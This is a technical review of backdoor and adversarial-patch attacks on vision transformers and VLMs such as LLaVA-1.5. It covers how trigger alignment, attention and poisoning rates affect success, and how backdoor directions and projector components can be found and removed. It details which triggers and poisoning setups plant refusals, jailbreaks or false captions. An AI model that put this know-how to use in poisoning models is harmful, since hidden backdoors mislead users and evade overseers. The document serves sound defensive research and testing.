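LLaVA-1.5 divides its 336-pixel input into a grid of 24 × 24 ViT patches, each 14 pixels wide, which gives 576 tokens. A 20-pixel square like that of Lyu and colleagues is wider than one patch, so it always touches at least two in each direction. If the square begins *s* pixels into a patch, with *s* between 0 and 13, it ends *s* + 20 pixels from the edge where that patch starts. It therefore touches two patches in that direction if *s* is 8 or less, and three if *s* is 9 or more.

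The same rule applies vertically, so the square touches four (2 × 2), six (2 × 3) or nine (3 × 3) ViT patches. If all 196 (14 × 14) possible alignments are equally likely, it touches four patches in 41 per cent of cases, six in 46 per cent and nine in 13 per cent. Even nine patches make up only 1.6 per cent of the 576 tokens.

The alignment also determines how much of the trigger each token receives:

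| Pixels into the ViT patch, across and down | Tokens changed | Trigger pixels in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 | 196, 84, 84, 36 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 100 in each |
| 11 and 11 | 9 | 196 in the centre, 42 in each side neighbour, 9 in each corner |

At an offset of 4, the square covers at most about half of any ViT patch. At an offset of 0 or 11, it covers one patch completely, so that patch's vector no longer depends on the picture. Moving the square by a few pixels can therefore give the model quite different vectors, although a person would see the square in almost the same place. If the square moves by exactly 14 pixels, all the shifts *Ed* stay the same but occur at neighbouring positions.

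A tester who knows the trigger can move it through the 196 alignments to cover every way it can fall on the grid. Moving it in steps of 14 pixels then keeps its alignment fixed, which isolates the effect of position in the image. Testing only a few corners of the image could miss a backdoor that depends on alignment.

### How attention spreads the change

A standard ViT adds one more vector, the summary token, which doesn't represent any patch. A classifier usually predicts the label from this token alone, so a trigger in the corner can change the label only by affecting the summary token. It does so through self-attention, which passes information between tokens in each layer.

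From every token, the layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, using three learned matrices. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* give a score, and the scores become weights that add up to 1. The new content for token *i* is the weighted average of all the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{h}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_n e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

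Here *h* is the length of the query and key vectors. Now let a trigger alter only token *a*. With a prime for the weights after the change, every other token *i* receives

$$\Delta o_i = \alpha'_{ia}\,\Delta v_a + \sum_j \left(\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij}\right) v_j$$

Token *i* takes in some of the altered value. The proportions in which it draws on all the tokens also change, because a higher weight for *a* leaves less for the others. The altered value can reach token *i* even if the weights don't change, so an attention map that looks normal doesn't rule out a trigger.

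Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a single token can become very influential. With 576 patch tokens and a summary token, equal scores give each of the 577 tokens a weight of 0.17 per cent. If the score of one altered token rises by 3, its weight becomes 3.4 per cent. A rise of 5 gives it about 20 per cent, and a rise of 6.4 gives it about half of the total. If a square alters nine tokens and all nine scores rise by 4.1, those tokens together receive about half of the total.

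A layer performs this calculation several times in parallel with different matrices, so the trigger may get a large weight in one calculation and almost none in the others. After one layer, every token can contain information from the altered one. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, a change at first affects only the area around it and spreads outwards over many layers.

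### What adversarial patches revealed

Researchers first studied this sensitivity by using adversarial patches on unpoisoned models. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared DeiT-small, a ViT, with ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size. They trained both the same way, because training methods alone can change how robust a model is. Each image was 224 pixels across, and the ViT divided it into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

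When the researchers optimised the pixels of one ViT patch, DeiT-small misclassified 61.5 per cent of the images and ResNet50 misclassified 30.6 per cent. The ViT did better than ResNet50 under ordinary damage, such as noise or blur. With 96 of the 196 patches damaged, it misclassified 7.4 per cent of the images, compared with 18.2 per cent for ResNet50. In visualisations, the ViT appeared to mostly ignore damaged patches but shift its attention towards optimised ones.

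Results from other architectures support this explanation. MLP-Mixer divides images into patches in the same way but has no attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it about as often as it fooled ResNet50. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local regions, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. Gu, Tresp and Qin made DeiT more robust by dividing the attention scores by a constant greater than 1. In the example above, halving the scores would reduce the altered token's weight from 50 to 4 per cent.

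Their position tests fit the patch-embedding formula. When they moved a finished adversarial patch by one pixel, it fooled DeiT-small on only about 0.3 per cent of images. The fine noise no longer lined up with the filters as they had optimised it to. When they moved it by exactly one ViT patch, it still fooled DeiT-small on about 8 per cent of images, and the smaller DeiT-tiny failed on 28 to 29 per cent. They describe such patches as "highly effective", which is too strong for the DeiT-small result.

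Poor alignment with the grid weakens an adversarial patch but does not necessarily stop it from working. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) concludes from results like those above that earlier patches had to line up precisely with the grid, which is true when a finished patch is moved. But when Gu, Tresp and Qin placed patches of the same size at random positions that could straddle several ViT patches, the attacks still fooled DeiT-small 47.9 per cent of the time.

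*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of altered pixels and the strength of the change. Its attack chooses an influential ViT patch and optimises it to attract attention and cause an error. The table gives the share of images each model still classified correctly when the attack could alter only one patch.

| Allowed change | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, any strength | 68.99% | 57.01% |
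| About 251 pixels, any strength | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| All 256 pixels, at most 8 levels each | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| All 256 pixels, at most 128 levels each | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| All 256 pixels, any strength | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The ViT was more robust than ResNet-50 to sparse or faint changes, but less robust to dense, strong ones. A micro-pattern trigger is closer to the sparse and faint cases, so these results don't suggest that ViTs are especially sensitive to it before poisoning.

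The two papers disagree about which model is more sensitive to faint changes. With a limit of 8 levels, Gu, Tresp and Qin fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2 per cent of images and ResNet18 on 2.9 per cent, while Fu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny more robust than ResNet18. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Fu and colleagues used published models with different training histories, chose the patch for each image and measured accuracy over all test images. Gu, Tresp and Qin matched the models' training and tested only images that both models had classified correctly. Neither result settles whether ViTs in general are more sensitive to faint local changes.

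### Triggers that fill one ViT patch

Backdoor researchers then designed triggers to fit the patch grid. *You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that self-attention makes ViTs more sensitive than convolutional networks to triggers the size of one ViT patch. The paper's attack, BadViT, optimises such a trigger to draw the model's attention. Yuan and colleagues also made less visible versions by limiting the trigger's strength, and they report that the attack depends relatively little on the number of poisoned examples.

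The number of altered ViT patches may affect an attack's success more than the number of poisoned images. *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a University of Oregon thesis, limited both while poisoning the data used to fine-tune DeiT, and limiting the patches reduced the success rate more. Altering only a few tokens per image therefore makes an attack less effective, even though attention can spread those tokens' influence.

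BadViT and similar attacks mostly assumed that the trigger would appear in the same position at test time as in training. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, April 2026) tested what happens when it appears elsewhere, measuring the attack success rate (ASR) at each position and averaging over all positions.

For the convolutional case, they used a small network and the 32 × 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. They placed a 3 × 3-pixel trigger in the top left corner or the centre during training, then tested it at all 900 possible positions. It worked only at the position used in training, and the ASR averaged about 10 per cent across all positions. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, a trigger with no effect could also score about 10 per cent if the count included images already in the target class.

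One experiment on a ViT moved a 16 × 16-pixel trigger across 224-pixel ImageNet pictures in steps of one patch, which gave 196 positions. After training with the trigger in the centre, the average attack success rate across these positions was 99.30 per cent when the trigger replaced the pixels and 79.76 per cent when a much weaker version was added to the picture. The researchers call this success away from the training position the "trigger radiating effect". It was weakest at the four corners. An added trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only along the top row and the left column, possibly because position vectors in trained ViTs are often similar within a row or column.

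Strengthening an added trigger in the centre from a Euclidean norm of 0.5 to 4 raised the average ASR from 67.01 to 98.89 per cent. The algebra makes this plausible, because a trigger that is eight times as strong shifts the vector eight times as far before the first rescaling. Alternating between two positions during training also raised the average by about 10 per cent for three pairs of positions away from the corners. With two opposite corners, however, the average was 68.82 per cent, lower than with the centre alone.

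The comparison between the two kinds of network isn't quite fair. The researchers moved the trigger by single pixels in the convolutional tests but by whole patches in the ViT tests. Moving the trigger by a whole patch leaves *Ed* unchanged, so it changed the token in the same way each time, and only the position vector differed. The ViT tests therefore show tolerance to moves along the patch grid, but they didn't cover shifts of a few pixels. The datasets, image sizes and trigger strengths also differed.

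Liu, Qiao and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a more capable convolutional network, on ImageNet and found average success rates of 5.04 and 7.52 per cent for two trigger sizes. But they trained these triggers only in the top left corner, which was also a poor starting position for the ViT's added trigger. A test starting from the centre, with equal steps for both networks, would be more informative.

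Some evidence suggests that a backdoor can still work when its trigger is slightly misaligned. In *MEGATRON*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) describe an attack in which the attacker supplies only correctly labelled images. They report an attack success rate above 90 per cent even when the trigger shifts slightly at test time. They optimised their trigger for transformers, so a plain square might tolerate less movement.

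### The 99.13 per cent result

The main attack in *PASTA* combines these findings. Each poisoned training image has the trigger at one of nine positions, and the attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. The objective also favours triggers that are hard to see and leave the attention map almost unchanged. The attacker has to control the whole training process.

On ViT-Base, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.13 per cent across all positions and four datasets. The table compares this result with those of two other attacks in the same tests. The BadNets version used a trigger the size of one ViT patch.

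| Dataset | PASTA | BadViT | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes | 98.87% | 100.00% | 14.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.97% | 100.00% | 14.54% |
| ImageNet | 97.70% | 99.83% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.99% | 99.84% | 11.24% |

BadViT therefore matched or exceeded PASTA on three datasets and was almost level on the fourth, but PASTA's trigger is better concealed because it changed the pixels far less. The BadNets results are more surprising. Its trigger replaces pixels, the type that averaged 99.30 per cent in the earlier experiment, yet it mostly failed away from its training position. Differences in the pattern or in the training position might explain this. In any case, using a ViT doesn't guarantee that an ordinary square will work across the whole image.

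The attack reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 77.34 to 73.38 per cent. The text of *PASTA* gives the largest loss as 2.96 percentage points, but this drop is 3.96 points. On four other ViT designs, the average ASR over all positions was at least 99.40 per cent, although one of them, BEiT-Base, lost almost 6 points of clean accuracy.

The attention maps of triggered and clean images looked much the same, and Liu, Qiao and colleagues say it is unclear how the model picks up the trigger. The attention formula allows the altered value to reach other tokens without a visible change in the attention weights, which could explain the result, but they did not test this. Dropping or shuffling ViT patches and watching the output may therefore help a tester find something that an attention map does not show.

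The trigger seems to depend on fine detail. On the ten ImageNet classes, a light 3 × 3 pixel blur reduced the ASR of a single trigger from 100 per cent to about 48 per cent, and a 5 × 5 blur to about 1 per cent. Ordinary resizing could weaken it similarly if someone added this trigger to a full-size photograph.

### From classifiers to vision-language models

All the success rates in *PASTA*, including the 99.13 per cent figure, come from image classifiers, so they don't estimate how often the attack would work on a VLM. Liu, Qiao and colleagues leave large VLMs to future work. Their attack trains the ViT itself to produce one fixed label. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder usually stays frozen, so poisoned fine-tuning data would have to teach the projector and the language model to respond to whatever change the trigger causes in the encoder's output. LLaVA-1.5 also drops the summary token and passes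 on the 576 patch tokens, so the language model can respond directly to the altered ones. That could make a local trigger easier to learn, but the classifier results can't establish whether it does.

The patch-embedding formula, the grid geometry and the spread through attention also apply to VLMs with this kind of encoder. Recent attacks on unpoisoned VLMs confirm that a changed encoder output can alter the generated text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) calculates slight pixel changes using only the vision encoder, and these are enough to produce misleading descriptions. An attacker who knows which public encoder a system uses may therefore not need access to the rest of the system.

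*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) examines Prismatic, a VLM with two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each encoder turns a 224-pixel image into 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. The model concatenates the two vectors for each position and passes the result through the projector, so a local pattern changes the same tokens through both encoders. The attack targets the vectors after the projector, because the projector may remove or weaken changes that look large before it.

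The original LLaVA's projector is a single matrix *W*, so a change Δ in the encoder's output becomes *W*Δ. Even if Δ is large, *W*Δ can be small if Δ lies in a direction that *W* shrinks. Testers who want to know how much of a trigger reaches the language model should therefore compare the visual tokens after the projector, as well as the encoder's output.

Research on local patterns in VLMs is recent. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used adversarial patches to attack robot-control models built on VLMs. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) claims that nobody had yet investigated such patches against large VLMs, which is true only under a narrow definition of "large VLM". Neither paper measures how well a VLM learns a fixed trigger, or how much the trigger's success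 depends on its alignment with the grid.

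## What does a trigger do to a model's internal activations?

Any visible pattern changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes inside its layers, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. To find the part of the change that causes the planted response, researchers compare activations on the same images with and without the trigger. They then add or remove the difference and check whether the response appears or disappears. Two 2026 studies used this kind of method, one on image classifiers and one on LLaVA-1.5.

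### The residual stream and the backdoor direction

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Neither part replaces a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If *h* is a token's vector after layer ℓ, then

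$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W_\ell^{\text{attn}} z_\ell^{\text{attn}} + W_\ell^{\text{mlp}} z_\ell^{\text{mlp}}$$

Each *z* is an intermediate result inside one of the two parts, and each *W* is the matrix that converts it into an update. A change made by an early layer stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so it can affect all the layers in between.

The backdoor direction is the average difference between a model's activations on triggered and on clean versions of the same images. For *N* pairs of images, with *x* for the activations on a clean image and *x*ₜ for those on its triggered version, the direction at layer ℓ is

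$$r^\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x_{t,n}^{\ell} - x_{n}^{\ell}\right)$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the trigger changed them by (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0) in three images. The average change is (4, 0), because the trigger's common effect remains while the part that depends on the image cancels out.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) calculates this direction in two ways. The first uses only the summary token, from which the classifier predicts the label, and gives a vector of 768 numbers in a ViT-Base model. The second joins the vectors of all the tokens, which gives 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers for a 224-pixel image. Both go by the same name, but the longer vector can contain a different change for each place in the image.

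### Adding and subtracting the direction

The researchers downloaded backdoored 12-layer ViT-Base classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection. The models had been trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, with poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Three of the seven attacks use a static trigger. BadNets and TrojanNN cover part of the image with a fixed pattern, and Blended mixes in a fixed picture. The other four attacks change each image differently. WaNet warps the image, SSBA adds noise specific to that image, BPP reduces the number of colour levels, and InputAware generates a new pattern for each image.

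If the direction represents the trigger, adding it to a clean image's activations should produce the planted label, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should restore the original label. Researchers call this activation steering. The averages below cover the 33 models whose attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90 per cent before any intervention.

| Intervention | Clean images given the planted label | Triggered images given their original label |
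|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 2.1% |
| Steering the summary token | 67.6% | 21.3% |
| Steering all tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |

For these averages, Karayalçin and colleagues used the layer where the combined effect of adding and subtracting rose most sharply from the previous layer. They did not adjust the strength of the steering or apply it at several layers, so a tuned version might do better.

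The 93.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A pattern added to the pixels shifts the input tokens by the same amount in every image, as the patch-embedding formula showed. Adding the all-token direction before the first layer would therefore have exactly the same effect as adding the trigger to the picture, and a working backdoor should respond. This applies only approximately to pasted squares, and less in later layers, but it means that success in the earliest layers is little evidence of what the model has learned. Steering the summary token is a stricter test, because the trigger's effect has to fit into one vector, and it worked on about two-thirds of clean images.

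### Removing the direction from the weights

A more permanent test changes the model so that it can no longer add anything to the residual stream along the backdoor direction. This is called weight orthogonalisation. With the direction *r* scaled to length 1, each matrix *W* that contributes to the stream becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

The product *r*ᵀ*W* measures how much of the matrix's output lies along *r*, and the formula subtracts that part. If *r* were (1, 0) and a layer's update were (3, 4), the edited layer would add (0, 4) instead. Karayalçin and colleagues applied the edit to the patch embedding and to the output matrices of every attention and MLP part. The formula requires a direction with the same number of entries as a single token's vector, so this test can't use the 151,296-number vector that gave the strongest steering result.

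Over the same 33 models, the edit cut the average ASR from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent. The edited models gave 64.7 per cent of triggered images their original label. This is below clean accuracy partly because some triggers also damage the picture. The small square used by BadNets hides very little of it. On CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the edit cut the ASR of BadNets from 78.7 per cent to zero and raised accuracy on triggered images to 80.7 per cent, close to the 81.8 per cent on clean ones. This model isn't in the average because no BadNets model trained on CIFAR-100 reached the 90 per cent cut-off.

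Most of the remaining 6.7 per cent comes from the blended attack on CIFAR-100. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, its attack success rate was still 53.9 per cent after the edit. A trigger that covers the whole picture may give the model several different signals, so removing one direction would leave the others.

Average clean accuracy can also hide damage to the target class, because losing one of 100 classes completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. The appendix gives a recall figure for each CIFAR-100 model, apparently the share of real target-class images that the model still recognises. (The figures are whole percentages, which fits a single class with 100 test images.) At the 5 per cent poisoning rate, removing the direction lowered recall from 91 to 70 per cent for BadNets, from 75 to 14 for WaNet and from 90 to zero for TrojanNN. In the TrojanNN model, the edit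 therefore seems to have removed the ability to predict the target class along with the backdoor. It did restore the original labels for 55.7 per cent of triggered images, but a tester who repairs a model this way should check the target class separately.

### Static and input-dependent triggers

Steering one layer at a time shows roughly where the model turns the pattern into a decision. With static triggers, the all-token direction worked best in the earliest layers, where the model has not yet combined evidence from different parts of the image. One ViT patch might contain an ear of the blended Hello Kitty cartoon and another part of its bow, so each position needs a different signal, which the all-token direction can provide.

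With the WaNet, BPP and InputAware attacks, the same method did not reach the backdoor's usual success rate in the early layers. The trigger's effect there differs from image to image, so much of it cancels in the average. A single fixed vector worked much better a few layers later, presumably because the model had by then converted many different distortions into one common signal.

Steering only the summary token had little effect in the early layers, but its success then rose sharply over two or three layers. Where this rise occurred depended more on the attack than on the dataset or the poisoning rate. For SSBA, it began around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. WaNet, SSBA and BPP reached the summary token earlier than the static triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect the faint changes made by these three attacks in each token separately, whereas a static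 pattern requires it to check particular positions. They did not test this explanation directly, and it probably does not hold for every patch trigger, since a small square may lie within a single token.

The contrast also appeared in two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, which the researchers fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet with 10 per cent poisoned data. With BadNets, all-token steering worked from the first layers, but summary-token steering worked only in the last few. With WaNet, all-token steering began to work after a few layers, and summary-token steering began to work around the middle layers. Swin has no summary token, so the researchers used the average over its tokens instead.

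### Looking for a backdoor in the weights alone

All of these tests require the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoored models without any images, by looking for a shortcut from the early layers to one label. The classifier's final matrix has a row *c*ᵢ for each class *i*, and a vector that resembles this row makes the class more likely. Early layers normally deal with simple features such as edges, so they have little reason to write strongly towards one particular class. The test counts how often they do:

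$$s_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\left|c_i^{\top} W_\ell\right|_j > t\,\right]$$

The outer sum runs over the first few layers, *j* runs over the entries of each product and *t* is a threshold. (The paper's description of the score adds up the large entries themselves, while its formula counts them.) The class with the highest score is suspicious if it is far ahead of the runner-up:

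$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{spread of the other scores},\ t)} > 3$$

The test takes about a minute per model. It identified the right class for WaNet and BPP over a wide range of settings, but SSBA was often borderline. It failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This fits the steering results, because those triggers reach the summary token later and the test examines only early layers.

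The test has other practical limits too. The researchers tried a grid of thresholds and layer counts, but someone testing an unknown model has to choose both in advance. The researchers report no false-alarm rate on clean models, and they say an attacker who controls training could evade the test fairly easily. The test also can't be applied to LLaVA-1.5 without changes, because that model's encoder has no classifier and therefore no row for a target class.

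### When only the projector is trained

*ProjLens* (2026) examines backdoors in a full vision-language model (VLM), LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers froze the vision encoder and language model and fine-tuned only the projector, the two-layer network between them, with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. Any new behaviour therefore had to come from the projector. They trained the model to produce four kinds of backdoor response, each with its own trigger and dataset, and also tried two smaller triggers.

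| Planted response | Trigger | ASR | Probe score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Noise over the whole image | 91.8% | 85.7% |
| Added phrase | 14 × 14-pixel green square | 98.3% | 82.1% |
| Caption for a different picture | Red prohibition sign at a random place | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| Jailbreak | Oil-painting style | 82.0% | 98.2% |
| Refusal | 7 × 7-pixel green square | 1.5% | 19.4% |
| Refusal | 14 × 14-pixel area of noise | 7.65% | 56.1% |

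The first four results show that training the projector is enough to plant a backdoor. The jailbreak model's score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, fell from 80.2 to 62.5 per cent, although *ProjLens* describes the models as keeping their general abilities.

The last column comes from a probe, a small classifier that the researchers trained to tell triggered images from clean ones using the visual tokens. F1 combines the share of flagged images that had the trigger with the share of triggered images that the probe flagged. For the 7-pixel square, the probe flagged only 11.5 per cent of the triggered images. For the small area of noise, it flagged 69.9 per cent, but fewer than half of the images it flagged had the trigger. Each picture appeared both with and without the trigger, so this is no better than guessing.

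*ProjLens* concludes that an attack succeeds only if the projector makes the trigger clearly distinguishable in the visual tokens. The two failed attacks fit this conclusion, but the four successful ones don't show that better separation means a stronger attack. Of those four, the jailbreak had the highest probe score but the lowest ASR, while the prohibition sign had the lowest probe score and an ASR of 97 per cent.

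The probe's design can explain the mismatch. Its input is the average of all 576 visual tokens, so a change in one token is divided by 576. The language model receives the tokens separately and can attend to a single one. In tests of TrojVLM, Lyu kept only the 1 per cent of image tokens that contained the trigger and set the rest to zero, and the ASR was still high. A probe applied to each token separately would be a fairer test of whether a small trigger is present.

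*ProjLens* attributes the failure of the 7-pixel square to the small number of visual tokens it affects. That can't be the whole explanation, because on LLaVA-1.5's grid both the 7-pixel square and the 14-pixel square that worked touch between one and four ViT patches. The larger square covers more of each patch, so it probably changes the tokens more. But the two backdoors also used different planted responses and datasets, and either difference could have made the 14-pixel one easier to learn.

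The two noise triggers are a better comparison because they had the same strength (a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels) and the same planted refusal. Noise covering the whole image gave an ASR of 91.8 per cent, while noise covering 14 × 14 pixels gave 7.65 per cent. Resizing may have contributed to the failures of both small triggers. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers added the triggers before or after resizing the images. If they added the 7-pixel square to a photograph 640 pixels wide before resizing, the square would have been less than 4 pixels wide when it reached the encoder. Small triggers have worked in other experiments, so these two failures don't establish a minimum size.

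### A few components of the projector's weights

To find where the projector stored the backdoor, the researchers subtracted its original weights from its poisoned ones. They then split the difference Δ*W* into simple components, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one pattern *v*ᵢ in its input and adds one pattern *u*ᵢ to its output, with strength σᵢ. In the second layer, the largest component held only about 20 per cent of the update's variance for three of the backdoors, and less than half for the jailbreak. This makes the backdoors harder to spot than if a single component held most of the update. The projector also had no special "trigger neurons". Its internal units were active about as often, and about as strongly, on triggered images as on clean ones.

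Removing a few large components disabled some of the backdoors. With the planted refusal active, the model's accuracy was 6.0 per cent. Subtracting the largest component from the second layer's weights raised it to 65.6 per cent, and subtracting two raised it to 70.5 per cent. For the jailbreak, removing the largest component of the first layer raised the share of harmless answers from 28.9 to 86.9 per cent.

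The opposite test was to add components of the poisoned update to the clean projector. Adding one component produced no refusals, but adding three in each layer produced refusals for 75.4 per cent of triggered images. A small part of the update was therefore enough to recreate most of that backdoor.

The repair worked better for some of the four than for others. With the green square, the only small patch trigger that succeeded, the backdoored model's captioning score started at 0.37, compared with 0.92 on clean images. Removing components from the first layer raised the green-square score to at most 0.42, and removing them from the second lowered it to 0.31. These scores show no sign of a successful repair, although they don't measure whether the planted phrase disappeared. The evidence for a compact backdoor is therefore strongest for the refusal and the jailbreak, whose triggers cover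 the whole image.

### A shared shift in the visual tokens

The researchers also compared the visual tokens that the original and poisoned projectors produce for the same image. This comparison measures what fine-tuning changed, whether or not the image contains a trigger. It differs from the backdoor direction defined above, which compares two versions of an image in one model.

For each image, the researchers found the main direction in which its tokens had moved. This direction was nearly the same for clean and triggered images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.92 for the refusal backdoor and above 0.99 for the other three. To interpret the direction, they compared it with the language model's vocabulary. For the refusal backdoor, the closest tokens often included "I", "m" and "given", which all occur in the planted sentence.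 That sentence begins with "I'm sorry" and ends with "the given instruction". The closest tokens also often included "nor", which doesn't occur in it.

Some tokens moved much further than others, and the distance each moved had a correlation above 0.95 with the norm, or length, of the vector the encoder supplied for it. *ProjLens* proposes that the backdoor works because fine-tuning pushes all tokens towards the planted response, and a trigger changes the norms of some tokens so that they move far enough to activate it.

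There is a simpler explanation for the correlation. If the projector were a single matrix, as in the original LLaVA, fine-tuning would move a token with encoder vector *h* by

$$\Delta E = \Delta W\, h$$

Doubling *h* doubles the movement, whatever the purpose of the fine-tuning. This is only approximate for LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers with a non-linear step between them, but one would expect a strong correlation after harmless fine-tuning too. One could test the proposed mechanism by lengthening or shortening the encoder's vectors for clean images and checking whether refusals appear, but the researchers did not report such a test.

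### Why clean images became likelier to produce a refusal

After poisoned fine-tuning, the model's average probability for the planted refusal on clean images rose from 13.3 to 50.9 per cent, yet the model still answered questions about those images normally. The shared shift could explain this.

The figure is not the chance that the model will refuse. The researchers supplied the planted sentence *y* one token at a time, recorded the probability of each next token, and took the geometric mean over all *T* tokens:

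$$P = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q)\right)$$

The probability of the whole sentence is *P* raised to the power *T*. For a 25-token refusal, a mean of 50.9 per cent gives the full sentence a probability of about one in 20 million, while the mean of 97.1 per cent for triggered images gives it a probability of nearly one in two.

The first token is also the main obstacle to producing the refusal. If the model gave "I" a probability of one in 10,000 on a clean image, but gave each of the remaining 24 tokens a probability of 72 per cent once the sentence had begun, the mean would still be about 50 per cent. *ProjLens* used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token, so the model would begin an ordinary answer and never reach the likely part of the refusal.

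The mean probability of the correct answer rose too, from 0.6 to 64.2 per cent, because fine-tuning also taught the model to answer questions from this dataset. Both means can rise because they refer to different sentences.

Since the language model was frozen, the higher refusal probability must have come through the altered visual tokens. The shared shift in those tokens is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not test whether subtracting it would lower the probability again. The measure may still be useful to a tester who suspects a particular planted sentence. An unusually high probability of that sentence on clean images could be a warning sign, but only when compared with a model fine-tuned on similar data without the poison.

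### How strong is the causal evidence?

The interventions are stronger evidence than correlations. If adding a direction produces the planted label, that direction is sufficient to produce it under the conditions of the test. If removing the direction stops the attack, the backdoor depended on it. Neither result rules out another way for the trigger to produce the label, and the blended attack on CIFAR-100 often still worked after the direction was removed.

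In the last layers of a classifier, the backdoor direction also mixes the trigger with its effect. Activations for triggered and clean images differ there partly because the model is about to predict the target label for the triggered ones. Adding such a difference could produce the target label even in a model without a backdoor. The lost recall in the TrojanNN and WaNet models is consistent with the removed direction containing some of the ordinary evidence for the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues recognise a related problem in their steering results, where subtracting the direction in a late layer may simply stop the model from predicting the target class.

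In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found that the backdoor direction in text-only language models overlapped with directions that cause a model to refuse harmful requests. When they removed only the backdoor direction, the model gave more harmful answers. A VLM might have the same problem, especially if the planted response is a refusal.

*ProjLens* did not compare the backdoored projector with one fine-tuned on the same data without poison. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean questions rose from 57.9 to 66.7 per cent, so part of the change in the weights and tokens must come from ordinary learning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for the weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each of six attacks, most of the main input directions in the poisoned update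 were within 30 degrees of those in a clean update, but one was more than 70 degrees away. The overall sizes of the components were nearly identical, which explains why *ProjLens* found no unusually large one.

Removing the unusual directions from the update cut the ASR to zero. Keeping only those directions gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also depended on changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes. This may be why *ProjLens* needed several components to recreate the refusal, although the two experiments used different data and triggers.

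Apart from the weight test on classifiers, the main analyses in both studies start from a known trigger, so they help explain a backdoor that someone has already found but don't detect new ones. The classifier results also may not apply to VLMs. If LLaVA-1.5's encoder stays frozen, it responds to a pattern the same way before and after poisoning, so a backdoor direction measured there reflects how CLIP encodes the pattern, not anything an attacker planted. Someone with a known trigger can check this by calculating the direction in both the suspect model and the original. If the encoder is unaltered, the directions will be the same throughout the encoder, and the first difference will appear in the visual tokens or later.

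## How reliably does a VLM learn a small trigger from poisoned training data?

A vision-language model (VLM) may learn a small trigger almost perfectly or not at all, and the amount of poisoned data seems to matter most. In the benchmark *BackdoorVLM*, a 30-pixel square never produced the planted refusal in LLaVA-1.5 when about 1 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. At about 5 per cent, it produced the refusal for 99 per cent of triggered images. Other researchers report high attack success rates for even smaller squares, but they poisoned at least 5 per cent of the data and mostly tested other models.

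### Twelve attacks on two models

The benchmark covers LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer open VLM. Three of its twelve attacks put the trigger in the text, five put it in the image and four use both. The researchers fine-tuned the projector and the language model on 20,000 clean examples of captions, questions and dialogues, and kept the vision encoder frozen. They added 200 poisoned examples for the 1 per cent poisoning rate and 1,000 for the 5 per cent rate.

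Each planted behaviour had its own definition of success. A refusal had to match a fixed sentence exactly, an appended phrase had to come at the end of the answer, and a jailbroken answer had to begin with "Sure, here is". For concept substitution, the model had to call a car a banana. For perceptual hijack, it had to describe the triggered image as the *Mona Lisa*.

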